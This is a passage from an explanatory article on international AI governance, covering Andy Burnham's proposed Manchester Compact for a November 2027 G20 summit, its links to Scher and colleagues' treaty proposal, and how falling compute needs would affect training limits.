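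Burnham hopes leaders will agree his Manchester Compact on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) reported that the institute was expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact emphasises openness and outside checks, which fits the approach of Scher and colleagues. They expect countries to build trust through transparency before accepting limits on training, as countries often have in arms control. The compact could therefore be a first step towards a treaty like theirs, although Burnham has not endorsed a ban.

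Unlike the group of more than 20 countries, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it has no inspectors, and its declarations are not binding. The United States also did not attend the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, which covered AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, training a model of a given ability will take about a third as much computing power by then as it does now. Any limit the leaders agreed on there would have to be about a third of one set today to have the same effect.
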